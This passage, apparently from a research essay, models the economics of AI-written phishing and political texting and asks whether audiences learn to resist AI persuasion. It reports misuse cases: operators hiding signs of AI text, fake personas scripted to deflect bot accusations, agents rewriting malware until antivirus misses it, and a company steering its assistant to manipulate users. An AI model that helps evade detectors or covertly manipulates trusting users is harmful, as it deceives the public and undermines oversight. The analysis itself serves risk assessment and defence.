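| 12.5%, about what training achieved | 47.1% | $85 | $53 |
| 50% | 26.9% | $46 | $14 |
| 90% | 5.4% | $5 | −$27 |
| 95% | 2.7% | about $0 | −$32 |

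The discount matters for estimating victims' losses, because halving the click rate halves the losses from a given number of emails. It has much less effect on whether the scam is worth running. Where wages are low, phishing stays profitable until the click rate falls by about 95%. For a scammer who could earn an American wage, it stays profitable until the rate falls by about 64%. No training or experience described so far has come close to a 95% reduction.

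Human experts can withstand a much smaller fall in the click rate. They take about 30 minutes per email, so they earn only $1.20 an hour above the global average wage, and a fall of about 35% would wipe that out. Tailored phishing can therefore remain worthwhile at some levels of public wariness that would once have made it pointless, because AI has made each attempt so cheap that a scammer can profit even if almost all of them fail.

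The estimate depends even more on the conversion rate, which Heiding and colleagues had to take from legitimate online businesses. Their lowest rate, 0.6%, gives a profit of $21 an hour, and their highest, 7.9%, gives $342. That is a 16-fold difference, while a 50% discount changes the result by a factor of about two. The dollar amounts are probably too high, because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. But even at the lowest conversion rate, the click rate would have to fall by 80% before the profit disappeared.

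The researchers also estimated that the software cost $16,120 to develop. If recipients don't discount AI-generated messages, a scammer has to email about 9,900 people to earn that back. With a 50% discount, the number rises to about 20,900. Coding agents have presumably made such software much cheaper to develop since then.

Filters could protect people from AI-written phishing emails where learning can't. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether emails looked suspicious, it caught all 301 AI-written phishing emails in their test and missed only some of the ordinary phishing emails. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model. A filter that stopped 97% of AI-written phishing emails would make even the low-wage scammer lose money. However, only 18 of the 381 emails in the test were legitimate. Claude wrongly flagged none of them, but with so few, its false-alarm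 rate could still be as high as about 15%, which would be too high for office use.

### Political texting and the short campaign

An election campaign needs its influence to last only until the vote. In *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, Persily (2026) expects AI to give poorly funded challengers a team of "volunteers" who converse with voters online or by phone. If such a campaign starts a month before election day, most voters will have few conversations with it. They might discover only after voting that it misled them.

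This kind of campaign loses more influence because voters forget its messages than because they learn to discount them, so the last few days before the vote matter most. Opponents and journalists also have the least time to answer messages sent then. Voters may still remember at the next election that a chatbot deceived them, but no experiment has followed people for that long.

The most plausible form of learning is that voters simply stop answering political texts from unknown numbers, much as they delete spam, without working out whether a person or a machine is writing. As an invented example, suppose a campaign texts 1 million people, 2% of them have a conversation, and 3% of those change their vote. The campaign gains 600 votes. If voters who reply learn to resist half of the persuasion, it gains 300. If the share who reply falls to 0.5%, it gains 150, even if the chatbot is as persuasive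 as before. Because a fall in replies could reduce the campaign's gain this much, a survey of reply rates over several elections would be at least as useful as another persuasion experiment.

Refusing to reply would also hurt campaigns that use human volunteers. A close race might be decided by 150 votes, so the tactic could still be useful even if voters heavily discounted the messages.

### Assistants and companions

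*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was still a leading model, argues that the time people spend with an AI they trust matters more than the force of any message. Evolution favored people who could manipulate others and resist manipulation themselves, so we shouldn't expect a stranger to change someone's important decisions in a short conversation. Friends and partners probably influence people far more, but their time is limited in a way that an AI's is not.

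The essay describes two ways this could happen. A user could form an emotional bond with a companion chatbot, giving it roughly the influence of a charismatic and opinionated partner. Or an assistant could be so reliable on everyday matters its user can check that the user also trusts it on matters they can't, and lets it choose and summarise their news. In both cases the sender controls the opinions. The essay gives each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible well before AI can make long-term strategic plans, but calls these numbers "very made-up".

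If this argument is right, the AI gains its influence through repeated contact, so an estimate that assumes experience reduces that influence could be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. In the experiments, people often grew more attached to a chatbot, or more willing to take its advice, with repeated contact, which fits the first half of the argument. There is almost no evidence on the second half, whether somebody can use that trust to change political or moral views, because the assistant in the field experiment seldom got to argue at length.

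The essay also argues that an AI doesn't have to change someone's mind permanently, as long as it brings them back before the effect wears off. A campaign that texts strangers can't count on them coming back, but people choose to open an AI assistant or companion every day.

The operator's restraint may therefore protect users of these products more than their own vigilance does. If a company steers its assistant clumsily, as when Grok brought up South Africa in chats about baseball, people notice within hours and journalists write about it. That gives companies a reason to steer rarely and mildly, or not at all. If they steer rarely and mildly, an estimate of the harm should assume that the effect on each user is small and that users don't learn to discount it.

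### How senders respond to learning

Senders already try to remove the cues that readers have learned. OpenAI found that operators behind two campaigns had deleted the long dashes from ChatGPT's text, in one case leaving a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian news site. One of them also asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist. The Russians who promoted the fake think tank told ChatGPT to hide any sign of their native language. Anthropic reports that other operators put lists of banned words in their AI agents' instructions. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes an earlier case in which fake accounts were instructed to answer with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots.

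Suppose that each message in a familiar style works 3% less well than the one before. Over 100 messages in the same style, the average effect is 32% of the first message's effect. If the sender switches to a fresh style after every ten messages, and each new style starts at full effect, the average is 88%. Switching styles gives no advantage if readers have learned to distrust the source or the whole channel.

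Senders also learn faster than audiences. The software that Heiding and colleagues built records who clicks on each link so that it can improve its prompts and templates, whereas a reader who believes a false claim may never find out that it was false. Attackers have already automated this kind of learning. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against antivirus products and rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. A propagandist could similarly revise messages until a detector of AI text no longer flagged them, or until more people responded.

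An audience is much harder to replace than a writing style. A new account starts with no followers, and the Rybar tweets suggest that followers matter more than anything in the text. One of the Chinese operators complained that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Criminal services are also hard to rebuild. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), phishing linked to the rental service Tycoon2FA fell by 92% after Microsoft's lawyers and investigators helped disrupt it in March. No service of similar size replaced it in the following months. Someone who saw only the drop in attacks might think the public had become more careful.

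### What safety frameworks assume

Many AI companies have a safety framework, a document that says which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks differ in whether they include persuasion.

OpenAI's framework originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because it did not meet the framework's new criteria for severe harm. The company said it would instead address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Its reports on influence operations are part of that work.

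Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

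None of these policies relies on audiences adapting. OpenAI argued that the harm was of a different kind and that other measures suited it better, not that people would learn to resist. Google DeepMind and the EU define the risk by what a model could do to people and don't account for what those people might have learned by then.

Risk estimates that leave out audience adaptation are probably cautious for phishing and political texting, because they don't count on a protection that might not arrive. But a test of how much one conversation persuades a stranger also leaves out the trust people build with an assistant over months, and the sender's ability to try a thousand versions and keep the best, so it could underestimate the risk from those threats.

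Investigations of misuse can find a propagandist who asks ChatGPT for tweets, because the company sees the request. They are much less suited to cases in which the company that runs the assistant or companion is itself the manipulator. Users can't rely on that company to report the manipulation, and their experience with the product is more likely to reassure them than to warn them.
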